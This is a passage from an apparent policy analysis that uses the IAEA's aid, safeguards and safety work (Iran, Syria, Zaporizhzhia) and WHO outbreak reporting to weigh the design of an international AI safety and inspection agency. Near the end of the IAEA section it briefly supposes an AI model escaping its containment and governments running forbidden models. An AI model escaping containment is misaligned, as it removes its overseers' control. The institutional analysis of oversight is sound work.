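An agency could also soften enforcement by continuing to help a state that deserves a penalty. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009) examined the IAEA's aid programme from 1997 to 2007. The auditors analysed IAEA financial records, interviewed American and IAEA officials, and looked at how US government laboratories had reviewed proposed projects. They found that neither the United States nor the IAEA systematically withheld aid from countries over concerns about terrorism or nuclear weapons. The groups in the following table overlap.

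| Recipients | Period | IAEA aid (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, which the United States listed as state sponsors of terrorism | 1997–2007 | 55.7 |
| India, Israel and Pakistan, which had not joined the NPT | 1997–2007 | 24.6 |
| 17 states and territories without a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force | 2007 | 6.7 |
| 62 states and territories without an Additional Protocol in force | 2007 | 43.2 |

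The $55.7 million has attracted the most attention but is the weakest evidence about enforcement. It paid for 111 projects over eleven years, many of them in fields such as medicine and farming, and the United States, not IAEA inspectors, decided which countries were on the terrorism list. The last two rows are stronger evidence. Thirteen of the 17 recipients without a comprehensive safeguards agreement were NPT members that had missed the treaty's 18-month deadline for concluding one, most of them by many years. Recipients without an Additional Protocol received 46% of all the aid disbursed in 2007. Accepting more inspection may have improved a country's chances of aid, as Getmansky found, but countries that refused it could still receive aid.

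The head of the aid programme defended this policy by telling the auditors that in the programme "there are no good countries and there are no bad countries". Requests were to be judged on technical merit, and only the Board could exclude a member. Staff who provided aid were not supposed to act on inspectors' suspicions. This protected recipients from politics, but it also meant that a country under investigation could keep receiving equipment and training unless the Board intervened.

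Outsiders could see little of what the IAEA was approving. US government laboratories reviewed 1,565 proposals between 1998 and 2006 to assess whether they might contribute to weapons, but had only the project's title for 97% of them. The laboratories still identified 43 proposals as potentially risky or in need of more information, and the IAEA approved at least 34 of those. The State Department could document its response to the laboratories' concerns in only one case.

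The IAEA's own safeguards staff were better placed to review proposals for aid, and in 2004 they began to do so, along with every request to buy equipment for a current project. But the agency kept the results confidential and refused to tell GAO even how many proposals had caused concern, so the auditors could not judge whether the reviews worked. The agency may have had good reasons for secrecy, since it treats information about a project as belonging to the country that receives the aid. However, outsiders cannot find out whether the aid department overrode warnings from the safeguards staff.

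Some of this had improved by 2011. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Aloise, 2011), GAO's testimony to Congress, reported that the IAEA was giving member states information about proposals earlier and that the State Department was tracking the risky ones better. The department still strongly opposed GAO's suggestion that the United States withhold its share of the money going to the four listed countries. It had argued in 2009 that paying in full helped maintain international support for the IAEA, including for safeguards, and that nobody had shown that any project in those countries had contributed to a weapons programme. GAO replied that the department had too little information to be confident of this.

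### Iran, 2005 to 2007

The IAEA helped Iran's nuclear power programme long before it accused the country of any wrongdoing. For 1995 to 1999, it budgeted about $1.3 million for work related to the Bushehr power plant, which the United States strongly opposed. In 2007 the State Department told Congress that three IAEA projects still supported Bushehr, and that the main nuclear supplier countries would have refused to sell Iran the same technology directly.

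In September 2005 the Board found that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations, but the agency's existing aid projects there continued. IAEA officials told GAO that the Statute gave the agency's staff no power to restrict aid, even to a state the Board had found in violation. The Board could have cut assistance under Article XII.C, but at first it did not.

In 2006 Iran asked the agency for help with a heavy-water research reactor at Arak. Iran said the reactor would make medical isotopes, but this type can also produce plutonium for weapons. The request was titled "Strengthening Safety Capabilities for the Construction of a Research Reactor", and the agency's staff approved it for funding. The United States and other members objected, and the Board did not approve it. The agency restricted Iran's existing projects only in February 2007, after a Security Council resolution on its nuclear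 activities. That was 17 months after the finding of a breach, and Iran still received about $1 million of aid during the year.

This sequence only partly supports the idea that the IAEA's promotional role softened its enforcement. The agency had an aid programme in Iran, but its Board still found the country in breach and reported it to the Security Council. However, the penalty most directly under the agency's control came late and at another body's prompting. Iran still saw some value in the relationship. After agreeing in 2015 to implement the Additional Protocol under a deal with six world powers and the European Union, it asked the IAEA to resume technical cooperation, according to Getmansky.

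An AI safety programme could receive requests like the one for Arak. Help with "safety" can include help with building the thing that needs to be safe, and a reviewer who sees only a request's title cannot tell whether it does. A government might ask for help with "containment testing" and receive engineers who improve its ability to run a forbidden model.

### Syria, 2008

Syria's case raised the question of how the IAEA should treat a suspected country before reaching any finding against it. In 2008 the agency was investigating claims that Syria had been building an undeclared nuclear reactor, while Syria was asking it for help with a feasibility study for a nuclear power plant.

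The Director General argued that it would be inappropriate to block the project before the agency had verified the claims. Several countries, including the United States, replied that approval would be "wholly inappropriate" while Syria was not cooperating fully with the investigators. The Board approved the project in November 2008. The United States did not try to stop it after receiving assurances that the IAEA would monitor the work closely, report on it as appropriate and make sure Syria used any equipment only for its intended purpose.

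Both sides had a reasonable argument. If an unproven allegation were enough to end assistance, any member with an intelligence service could disrupt a rival's projects by making one. But the objectors were complaining about Syria's conduct during the investigation, which they could judge without knowing whether the allegation was true. By approving the study, the Board gave up a chance to make assistance depend on cooperation with inspectors. The assistance also seems to have done little to improve access, since Roberts still cited Syria in 2012 as a country that might keep denying inspectors entry to suspect sites.

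A feasibility study would not have brought Syria much closer to a bomb, and the Board may have thought a public quarrel over it would do more harm than good. A separate nuclear aid agency with no inspectors would still have had to decide whether to help Syria, probably with less knowledge of the investigation.

### Did the aid help states to seek weapons?

An agency that promotes a technology may help cause the violations it is supposed to catch. Brown and Kaplow tested this in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), using data on IAEA technical cooperation projects since 1972. They reasoned that some kinds of aid make a weapons programme cheaper and so more likely. They found that states receiving aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps by which uranium becomes reactor fuel and then waste, were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. The association was statistically significant and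 large enough to matter in practice. Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) had reached a similar conclusion about aid between states, using more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed from 1950 to 2000. The link was especially strong for countries facing security threats.

A government already considering a bomb has good reason to ask for fuel-cycle help, so the aid might be a result of its ambitions rather than a cause. Getmansky found that this type of assistance went to relatively well-off members, which are also the most able to afford a weapons programme. Comparing states whose requests the IAEA granted with similar states it refused would be more convincing, but the agency does not publish its refusals. Brown and Kaplow's result also concerns only one kind of project, so it is no reason to worry about aid for cancer treatment or pest control.

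Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, argued that civil nuclear aid can hold back a weapons programme. Suppliers often fail to pass on the knowledge that comes from hands-on experience, though critics tend to assume that recipients get everything suppliers give. Cooperation also gives scientists foreign contacts and better career prospects, which makes them harder for a government to control. They can leave for a job abroad or stay and argue, and they have less reason to devote years to a secret project that other countries condemn.

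Hymans tested the argument on Yugoslavia under Tito. This was a difficult case for it because the United States, the Soviet Union and European states all gave the country generous nuclear help when controls were minimal, which should have produced weapons if aid leads straight to them. Instead, Yugoslav scientists used their international ties to resist or leave, which hastened the programme's collapse. One case cannot show how common this is, and Hymans accepted that civil cooperation had advanced some other states' weapons capacity.

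Hymans may be right, and so may Brown and Kaplow, because they studied different stages. Aid might tempt more governments to start a weapons programme and also make it harder for some of them to finish. Hymans conflicts more directly with Fuhrmann, who also linked aid to successful programmes. Hymans pointed out that Philipp Bleek's statistical work did not support Fuhrmann's claim and in some versions found that states receiving civil aid were less likely to acquire weapons. The evidence is too divided to show that IAEA aid has increased the number of nuclear-armed states, but it justifies closer scrutiny of fuel-cycle projects.

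### Should the agency have been split?

Roberts argued on organisational grounds for more separation between promotion and policing. Expanding nuclear power gives inspectors more facilities to check, and the agency's budget has grown slowly, so success at promotion makes policing harder. Member states have never settled which goal should come first. Roberts suggested organising the IAEA more strictly by mission, perhaps with separate reports to the Board and the Director General, so that the conflict would reach them instead of being settled by lower-level officials. This would be a much smaller change than creating two agencies, and the Director General would still be tempted to soften enforcement for the sake of the aid programme.

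Some opponents of nuclear power go further and object to promotion itself. CounterPunch's *The IAEA Cannot Both Police Proliferation and Promote Nuclear Power*, by the campaigner Linda Pentz Gunter, argued that spreading civil nuclear technology gives countries the means to build weapons. Moving promotion to a separate agency would hardly address that objection.

In the 1998 speech, the IAEA's Director General replied that people often misunderstood the agency's twin role as contradictory. He argued that the agency was never meant to promote nuclear energy commercially, but to offer objective analysis, expert advice, standards and credible verification. He added that public trust in the safeguards against military use would influence how much nuclear power contributed to the world's energy supply. He also recommended a fresh look at nuclear energy as a way to limit climate change, so even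 in this speech analysis was hard to distinguish from advocacy.

The better defence of combining the two roles is political. Davenport, drawing on Roehrlich's history, described both as necessary to win and keep international support for the agency. Without the aid, developing countries would have had much less reason to join an agency that many of them saw as a way for the great powers to restrict their access to technology. A split today would be less risky than in 1957, because the NPT obliges most states to accept inspectors anyway. But it would still remove an incentive to join the voluntary Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA its best chance of finding hidden plants. Losing that incentive would be a serious drawback, and the record gives little evidence that a split would improve enforcement.

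### If safety takes the place of promotion

An AI agency that combined policing with safety would avoid one of the IAEA's problems, which is that promoting a technology adds to the sites inspectors have to watch and may give a future violator useful skills. Safety engineers have less reason to do either, though the Arak request shows that the line between safety help and promotion has to be enforced. WAICO is closer to the IAEA's position because its main job is to spread AI. If its members ever gave it inspectors, it would face the same conflict between spreading a technology and tracking who misuses it.

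Safety work would probably attract members less than nuclear aid did. The IAEA's bargain appealed to countries that wanted a technology they lacked, while the richest members paid most of the bill. The leading AI countries already have the technology. An AI agency could warn them about accidents elsewhere, which even a leading developer cannot do alone, but only if other members reported those accidents honestly.

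That dependence on honest reports is the largest difference between the two kinds of cooperation. A government that asks the IAEA for help with tsetse flies or radiotherapy does not have to admit a mistake, so it can accept the help even if it distrusts the inspectors. Technical cooperation survived the disputes over Iran and Syria, but that is weak evidence that a developer would report its failed safeguards to an agency that might accuse it.

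Withholding help would also be a less suitable punishment in AI than in nuclear power. When the IAEA cuts a project that supports a power plant, the country that broke the rules bears most of the loss. If an AI agency withdrew its containment experts from a country that had trained a forbidden model, an accident with that model would become more likely and could harm other countries. The agency would do better to keep giving safety help to states under investigation, and even to proven violators, and to punish violators in other ways.

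## Has the IAEA's policing harmed its nuclear safety work?

The same Director General and Board oversee the IAEA's inspections and its work helping members prevent nuclear accidents, which makes the IAEA the closest existing model for a combined AI agency. If fear of inspectors makes engineers and regulators less candid, the effect should appear in the IAEA's safety work and be strongest in a country whose government is in open conflict with the inspectors.

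### How safeguards and safety work

Safeguards rest on a binding agreement. Iran's has been in force since 1974, according to the IAEA's list of the country's nuclear treaties, *Iran, Islamic Republic of*. Inspectors check what the state has declared by counting items, taking samples and reviewing footage from the agency's cameras. The Director General reports the results to the Board, which can find the state in non-compliance. The Board must then inform all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly, as the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) notes.

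The IAEA's safety standards are voluntary, except in projects that the agency assists. Governments can invite a team, made up largely of experienced engineers from other countries, to review a power plant. The team watches the staff at work, compares their practices with the standards and recommends changes. The IAEA reported that after one such review at Russia's Novovoronezh plant, the director thanked the team for its suggestions and said the reviewers had found the plant's practices well aligned with the standards. Other teams review national regulators, and the agency also advises on radiation, transport, waste and emergencies.

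In 1994 governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Each member writes a report, normally every three years, on how it meets the treaty's broad duties. Other members send written questions, and they all meet in Vienna to discuss the answers in private. Inspectors don't check whether the reports are true, and members face no penalty for a bad one. The drafters relied on governments' reluctance to look careless in front of their peers. One of the duties is to keep nuclear regulators separate from anyone who promotes nuclear energy. The IAEA, which serves as the treaty's secretariat, does not make this separation in its own organisation.

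| | Safeguards | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| What a state must accept | A binding agreement, which the NPT requires of most states | Voluntary standards, plus the Convention if it joins |
| Who visits | Inspectors, by right | Reviewers, by invitation |
| What they check | Whether nuclear material is where the state declared it | How well a plant or regulator meets the standards |
| Who sees the results | The Board, in confidential reports that often leak | The host, then usually the public |
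| What follows a bad result | Possible referral to the Security Council | Recommendations and often a return visit |

Iran has never joined the Convention, which is unusual for a country with a working power reactor. But the Convention had been open for eight years when Iran's secret enrichment plant came to light in 2002, so the dispute with inspectors cannot be the original reason it stayed out. Since 2000, Iran has been bound by two treaties that governments drew up after the Chernobyl accident, one on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents and one on helping after them.

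The IAEA's safety work requires so little of governments that harm to it would be hard to detect. A regulator that feared the agency's policing could keep attending safety meetings but say less.

### Why plant operators set up their own body

The Chernobyl accident in 1986 was an early test of a government's candor with the IAEA about safety. That August a Soviet delegation gave experts in Vienna a long and unusually detailed account. But it blamed the plant's operators for most of the accident and played down flaws in the reactor's design, and the agency's advisory group corrected this only in 1992. Fear of safeguards probably doesn't explain the omission, because the Soviet Union openly had nuclear weapons and no inspector was going to accuse it of seeking them. It was also still running reactors of the same design at other plants, which may have given it a different reason to play down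 the flaws.

After the Chernobyl accident, companies that ran nuclear plants concluded that another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. Yet engineers in East and West had few direct contacts. In 1989 the companies founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow. They modeled it on an institute that American power companies had created after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Operators in that institute reviewed one another's plants and kept the results private. WANO's membership now covers nearly every commercial nuclear plant, including Iran's.

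For plant staff, a WANO review is much like an IAEA one. World Nuclear News' *Peer review of floating nuclear plant* describes a team of 13 that spent two weeks on Russia's floating power station, observing operations and examining documents on subjects from maintenance to emergency preparedness. The difference is that WANO gives its report to the operator, not to governments or the public, so a shift supervisor can admit to a bad habit without seeing it in a newspaper or hearing about it from the regulator. The operator can publicise whatever it likes. Rosatom, the state company that runs the floating station, announced that the reviewers had found fewer areas for improvement than in 2022, but outsiders can't check how serious those areas were.

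It seems unlikely that the operators also wanted to avoid the IAEA's inspectors. Many of the founders came from the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, where the IAEA inspected civil plants only by voluntary arrangement. The American institute had adopted confidentiality ten years earlier, with domestic regulators, journalists and insurers in mind. The information that operators wanted to share, about faulty valves or poor training, would have been little help to anyone looking for missing uranium.

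Nuclear operators would probably have lost confidence in the IAEA even without inspectors, because its members are governments, which employ the regulators. AI developers could object to an international safety body made up of states for the same reason, even if it had no power to accuse anybody.

### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, for the first time in 20 years. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites the next day, and the United States attacked three nuclear sites on the night of 21 June, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Iran*. The timing makes it nearly impossible to separate Iran's reaction to the finding from its reaction to the attacks.

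Iranian politicians soon accused the agency of spying. Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025) reported that an adviser to the speaker of parliament claimed Rafael Grossi, the Director General, had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists, and said Grossi could no longer enter the country. A week later, Iran International's *UN nuclear inspectors hid microchips in their shoes, Iranian MP alleges* (2025) reported that allegation from a senior lawmaker. A government at war had some reason to worry about who might read inspectors' notes on an underground plant, since they would interest anyone planning to bomb it, though some of the accusations may have been for show.

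In early July, a new law ordered Iran's government to suspend all cooperation with the IAEA "under the Treaty of Nonproliferation of Nuclear Weapons and its related Safeguards Agreement" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025). According to the Stimson Center, the law banned new cameras, visits by inspectors and reports to the agency, and left the Supreme National Security Council to decide any exceptions.

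Iran made exceptions within weeks. The IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors returned in August 2025 to Bushehr, the country's only nuclear power plant, and that by November they had visited many of the other sites that the bombing had not damaged. Iran still kept them out of the bombed sites. When the Board passed a resolution in November urging full cooperation, Iran cancelled an agreement on how inspections of those sites would resume (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). Iran was clearly responding to the Board's resolution, since no new attack had taken place.

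The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Inspectors made a routine inspection at Bushehr around the start of June, according to the IAEA (2026), and another in mid-September, but did not get into any other Iranian site.

On 9 September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) gave the vote as 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, and noted that Russia and China could veto any sanctions. The Board had held back when it made its finding in June 2025 and at four later meetings, hoping that Iran would change course. According to the British government's published account, the Board was protecting the chance of a diplomatic settlement. Safety cooperation was not a factor, so although the delay looks like softened enforcement,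 a pure inspectorate with the same members would have faced the same choice.

By November 2026 the two sides' positions had barely changed. Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while Iran was under military threat, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Since June 2025 the agency had been unable to verify about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, close to weapons grade. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

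### Did the safety contacts stop too?

Iran's emergency reporting continued, with one interruption. Grossi said in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that the IAEA's emergency centre followed the state of the nuclear sites during the June 2025 attacks through constant communication with Iranian authorities. On 2 March 2026, after the second war had begun, the IAEA (2026) said that Iran's nuclear regulator had not responded to its attempts at contact, and added that the conflict was limiting communications.

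Two weeks later Iran was reporting again. It told the agency that a projectile had hit the grounds of Bushehr on 17 March without causing damage, according to Agence France-Presse's *UN watchdog says projectile struck Iran nuclear power plant* (2026). In April it reported the fourth such incident in recent weeks, in which a fragment had killed one of the plant's guards, according to UN Geneva's *UN nuclear agency chief ‘deeply concerned’ by reports of latest attack* (2026). The quick recovery suggests that Iran's silence was due more to the difficulty of communicating under bombardment than to suspicion of the agency.

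The wording of the law may have helped. It suspended cooperation under the NPT and the safeguards agreement but did not mention the accident treaties, so Iran could refuse the IAEA's inspectors and still speak to the IAEA's emergency centre without breaking its own law. Separate treaties gave Iran some of the flexibility that separate agencies would have given it.

These reports are weak evidence of Iran's candour, however. Iran had good reason to publicise attacks on a civilian reactor and could not be penalised for reporting them. It would also have struggled to hide a serious release of radiation, because a monitoring network of 48 countries would have detected one from a damaged power reactor, according to the IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (7)* (2025). A better test would be whether Iran reported a mistake by its own operators that left no trace abroad.

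The visits to Bushehr were safeguards inspections, so they don't show that safety cooperation continued either. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in August 2025 that the country could not completely cut ties with the agency because the plant needed new fuel rods and inspectors had to be present when they were loaded (Dawn, *Iran says it ‘cannot completely’ break with UN N-watchdog*). Russia supplies the fuel, and an Iranian spokesman later said that the inspections took place under a contract with Russia as well as under safeguards (Теляшев, 2026, *В МИД Ирана заявили, что инспекции МАГАТЭ на АЭС "Бушер" проводятся регулярно*). Iran tolerated inspectors at the only site where refusing them would have meant losing electricity.

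Iran's use of ordinary safety help is better evidence of how it regarded the agency before the war. An Iranian institute asked for an IAEA safety review of two small research reactors, according to the IAEA Bulletin. In January 2024 the IAEA approved *Enhancing the Infrastructures of the Iran Nuclear Regulatory Authority*, a project to strengthen Iran's nuclear regulator. By then inspectors had been pressing Iran for years about uranium traces at undeclared sites, but that bitter investigation had not stopped Iran from accepting safety assistance. It is unclear whether work on the project continued after the attacks. Iran still took part in the Board's committee on technical cooperation in November 2026, according to a list of statements by Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026).

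One hint of distrust on the safety side comes from Iran. In September 2026, after another delegation raised concerns about the Bushehr nuclear plant, Iran invited the states around the Persian Gulf to visit it for a safety briefing, according to *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), published by Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna. Iran could have asked for an IAEA safety review, which would have been more convincing to an engineer. But the invitation may not reflect distrust, because the neighbours are most at risk from an accident and inviting them was also good diplomacy.

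The dispute over inspections has also deprived the safety staff of information about the bombed sites. To judge whether damaged containers might leak, they would need to know the uranium's location and condition, which Iran has refused to tell the inspectors.

Iran has also used safety as an argument against inspection. Its ambassador, Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, told the Board that the war had made safe access impossible and that nuclear safety principles should affect how states interpret the safeguards agreement. The Western powers answered that, according to Grossi, no technical obstacle remained. One advantage of combining the missions is that an agency with its own safety engineers can judge whether a site is too dangerous to enter, though its judgment is less persuasive when the agency itself is seeking access.

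### The mission to Zaporizhzhia

Ukraine is a more hopeful case. Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. Ukrainian staff kept running it under occupation while shells landed nearby. In September 2022 Grossi led an IAEA team across the front line. Some of its members stayed behind, and the agency maintained a continuous presence at the plant by rotating its staff.

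The agency went at Ukraine's request and treated the plant as Ukrainian, so Ukraine's safeguards agreement applied. The team was responsible for both safety and safeguards from the start. Safety and security specialists looked at the damage, the backup systems and the control-room staff's working conditions, while safeguards inspectors checked that the nuclear material was still where it should be. The experts who stayed worked mostly on safety, monitoring the power lines and cooling water that keep the reactor fuel from overheating, and the agency published regular updates on what they saw.

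A single agency had practical advantages here. It needed only one agreement on safe passage, and the urgent safety work gave both governments a reason to admit a team that included inspectors. The inspectors also helped Ukraine. In October 2022, Russia claimed that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive packed with radioactive material. Ukraine invited the inspectors to the places in question, and they found no sign of undeclared nuclear work.

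Both sides had reservations about the mission. Ukraine's nuclear power company had at first objected that a visit would help legitimise the occupation. The Russian managers kept the experts out of some areas for long periods, which made it harder to assess the plant's safety and to establish who was using it and for what purpose.

Russia has never fully explained why it let the team in, but several motives are plausible. It blamed Ukraine for the shelling and may have wanted witnesses. Receiving an international mission made its control of the plant look more normal. Rosatom sells reactors abroad and would lose business after a disaster. Foreign leaders, including France's president, were also pressing for access.

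Russia also had little to fear from the inspectors. Any missing material would have fallen under Ukraine's safeguards agreement, and Russia was unlikely to be accused of seeking a bomb because it was already a recognised nuclear-armed state. The agency reported explosions and drone strikes at the plant but did not say who had carried them out. The Board went further and passed resolutions calling on Russia to leave, but Russia still let the mission stay.

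Zaporizhzhia therefore shows that safety experts and inspectors can work side by side in terrible conditions when the government that controls the site is not the one under inspection. It is much weaker evidence that a government under suspicion would let them in. A state might similarly admit an AI agency's engineers after an accident if they promised to let others decide who was to blame, but an agency that also handled security could hardly make that promise.

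### How far did suspicion spread?

Fear of spying, one of the four routes by which suspicion could reach safety work, is evident in Iran. It affected the safety mission directly when Iranian politicians accused the Director General, who also heads the safety staff, of helping Israel. The United States made the fear worse in 2026 by offering up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran responded by writing to the agency about the need to keep its information confidential. But Iran kept reporting the strikes at Bushehr to the agency's emergency centre, so the fear was directed mainly at the inspectors.

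Iran also retaliated, though not mainly against voluntary cooperation, the easiest target for an accused government. It restricted inspections, which its enemies wanted, but stayed in the discussions on technical aid, which it wanted for itself. A leading AI power might act differently if it contributed more expertise to a safety programme than it received, because cutting the programme would hurt other countries more than itself.

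So far, doubts about the agency's impartiality have mostly concerned its safeguards work. Iran, Russia and China jointly complained that Iran's referral to the Security Council risked politicising a technical matter, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Yet two months earlier, Russia's Rosatom had held its latest round of consultations with the IAEA, after which Grossi spoke to reporters about the safety of Bushehr, as Today.Az's *IAEA* (2026) reported. Gulf governments also turned to the agency after a drone damaged the power supply of the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates in May 2026. Grossi visited the plant and met leaders of four Gulf states to discuss nuclear safety. States that had not been accused seem to have kept working with the agency as before.

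None of these cases shows the IAEA using a safety report as evidence in an accusation, or a regulator withholding one for fear that it would. This kind of harm matters most for AI, but nuclear energy is a poor place to look for it. A report about a faulty pump or an exhausted operator reveals almost nothing about whether a country is diverting uranium, so a government can usually report safety problems frankly without revealing any diversion. In AI, safety and security information would routinely overlap, because an honest account of how a model escaped its containment also reveals what the model can do.

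## What does the WHO show about health cooperation under suspicion?

A disease outbreak is more like an AI accident than a faulty reactor pump is, because the facts that help to stop an outbreak can also show who caused it. A virus sample lets laboratories design a vaccine, but it may also point to a careless laboratory or a weapon. The WHO needs governments to share such facts, yet it has no inspectors and no weapons treaty to police. Its experience therefore shows how much suspicion a health body faces without an inspectorate, and so how much a separate AI safety body might face, though it doesn't show how much harm an inspectorate would add.

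### How the WHO hears about outbreaks

Under the International Health Regulations, which WHO members adopted in 2005, a government should assess reports of urgent health events within 48 hours. Officials ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread to other countries and whether it could lead to limits on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. It must always report a few diseases, including smallpox and human cases of a new type of influenza.

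Governments do not always report, so the WHO also uses unofficial reports from sources such as doctors and news sites. Before acting on one, it must ask the government concerned to verify it, and the government has 24 hours to send at least a first reply. The WHO also offers to help assess the event. If the government declines, the WHO may tell other countries what it knows. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the WHO's office in China learned of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. The WHO asked China for verification the next day, and China replied on 3 January.

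The unofficial sources make silence riskier for a government, and the offer of help makes a report more valuable. The Regulations also limit what the WHO may do with an official report. The WHO's *Review and approval of proposed amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2005), the draft that the chair of the negotiations circulated that January, generally barred the WHO from passing such a report to other countries until certain conditions applied, such as confirmed international spread. The final version kept this approach. A government that reports therefore gets some privacy, while one that refuses help may lose control of what others hear. But the Regulations offer little protection from travel bans and lost trade once an outbreak becomes public.

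### The dispute over deliberate releases

The negotiators disagreed about whether the Regulations should mention deliberate releases. Whelan (2008), the Irish diplomat who chaired the talks, writes in *Negotiating the International Health Regulations* that the question drew them into discussing the shortcomings of arms control agreements, particularly the Biological Weapons Convention. That treaty bans germ weapons but has no inspectorate, and some governments did not want a health agreement to fill that gap.

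In December 2004, a proposal from a panel advising the UN Secretary-General made the talks harder. The panel wanted the Security Council and the WHO to agree on how to work together in a suspicious outbreak. Under the proposal, the Council might send experts who reported directly to it and might order states to comply. Whelan was trying to persuade more than 190 countries to accept binding rules voluntarily, and found the threat of Council action "problematic". The negotiators contacted officials in New York to explain how sensitive the talks were. This looks like a mild case of spillover of suspicion. It came from a possible link with the Security Council, since nobody was proposing to give the WHO its own inspectors.

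The January draft had a separate article on suspected intentional releases, in square brackets because countries had not agreed on it. A government with evidence of such a release would have had to give the WHO "all relevant public health information, materials and samples", so far as its security and law enforcement requirements allowed. The negotiators settled the matter in the last session, which ended on 14 May 2005. One delegation made clear that it was not joining the consensus, but nine days later the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO members, adopted the Regulations unanimously.

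The final article drops the word "intentional" and the exception for security and law enforcement. It requires governments to share information about any unexpected or unusual event that may become an international emergency, "irrespective of origin or source". PAHO, the WHO's regional organisation for the Americas, explains that this includes natural, accidental and deliberate releases. A health ministry can therefore report a strange outbreak without first deciding whether it was an attack, and without accusing anyone. This wording was a good solution, and an AI agreement could copy it by requiring reports of any serious loss of containment, whatever the cause. But the negotiators also dropped the duty to provide "materials and samples", an omission that soon mattered.

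### Who investigates a suspected attack?

If an outbreak or poisoning might be an attack, the WHO leaves the investigation to the UN. Any UN member can ask the Secretary-General to investigate an alleged use of chemical or biological weapons through an arrangement called the Secretary-General's Mechanism. The mechanism has no standing inspectorate, so the UN assembles a team from experts and laboratories that governments have nominated. Under a 2011 memorandum, the WHO can lend technical help, but the Secretary-General directs the investigation and reports the findings. The WHO's job is to help care for the victims and stop any disease from spreading.

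Events in Syria tested health cooperation under suspicion in 2013. In March the Syrian government asked the UN to investigate an alleged chemical attack at Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo, and France and Britain asked it to investigate other incidents as well. The Secretary-General appointed a Swedish scientist, Åke Sellström, to lead a team with experts from the WHO and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty banning those weapons. Arguments about access kept the team out of Syria for months.

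The investigators finally reached Damascus in August, three days before rockets hit the suburbs of Ghouta. They entered Ghouta under a temporary ceasefire, after a sniper had fired on their convoy. They interviewed survivors and medical staff, took blood and urine samples, and collected soil and rocket fragments. In September they reported clear and convincing evidence that the rockets had carried the nerve agent sarin. They did not say who had fired the rockets, because that was outside their mandate. States later gave that task to other investigators.

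The WHO kept its office in Damascus and continued working with the government, including on vaccination after polio reappeared in Syria that autumn. So lending experts to a weapons investigation did not end its health work, although the separation between health and security bodies may not be the only reason. The team had not named a culprit, and Syria badly needed medical aid. Critics also accused the WHO of deferring to the government over health care in opposition areas. If they were right, the government had another reason to let it stay.

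A suspected biological attack would be a harder test. Sarin does not spread from patient to patient, so doctors can treat its victims without knowing where the rockets came from. In an epidemic, the WHO and the investigators would want many of the same samples and patient records at the same time, and a government that distrusted the investigators might withhold them from both. A serious AI incident would pose the same problem, since safety engineers and treaty inspectors would both ask for the logs.

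### Indonesia's flu samples

In the mid-2000s Indonesia had more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country. It sent virus samples to a WHO network of laboratories, which used them to track changes in the virus and prepare vaccine strains. Around the end of 2006 Indonesian officials learned that an Australian company had made a trial vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesia had supplied the virus freely but would have had to compete with richer countries to buy the vaccine. From early 2007 it withheld nearly all its samples. Because the International Health Regulations required governments to share information but did not clearly mention samples, Indonesia could argue that it was breaking no rule.

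This first complaint was about fairness, since a poor country might supply the virus and then go without the vaccine. It did not depend on suspecting the WHO of spying. Many developing countries shared the complaint, which resembles their objection to joining an atomic agency that would inspect them but not help them.

The fear of weapons became prominent later. In a 2008 book, Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, suggested that the United States might use the samples to develop biological weapons. Supari pointed out that genetic data from the WHO network had reached Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. Los Alamos hosted a database of flu sequences that scientists used for ordinary research. Supari had no evidence of a weapons programme, and American officials dismissed the idea. But the samples had gone to one laboratory and the data had reached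 another with a military purpose, and Indonesia had no way to track either.

WHO members settled the dispute in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries agreed they should share flu viruses with pandemic potential, and standard contracts now govern what laboratories and companies do with them. Companies that use the network help pay its running costs. Those that receive samples from it also promise benefits, such as a share of their vaccine production in a pandemic. An electronic system records where the samples go. The Framework has no weapons inspectors and no penalty for a country that does not share its viruses.

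The settlement suggests that Indonesia cared more about vaccines than about weapons, because the system it joined offered a better deal on vaccines but only tracking to address its fear about weapons. The evidence is not conclusive, since by 2011 Supari had also left office and the US Navy had closed a medical laboratory in Jakarta that some Indonesian politicians suspected of spying. Even so, the case is a reason not to take every accusation of espionage at face value, because a government that wants a better bargain may get more attention at home by talking about spying. An AI safety body might do more for cooperation by sharing benefits fairly and recording who has opened an incident report than by having a separate headquarters.

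### The search for the origins of COVID-19

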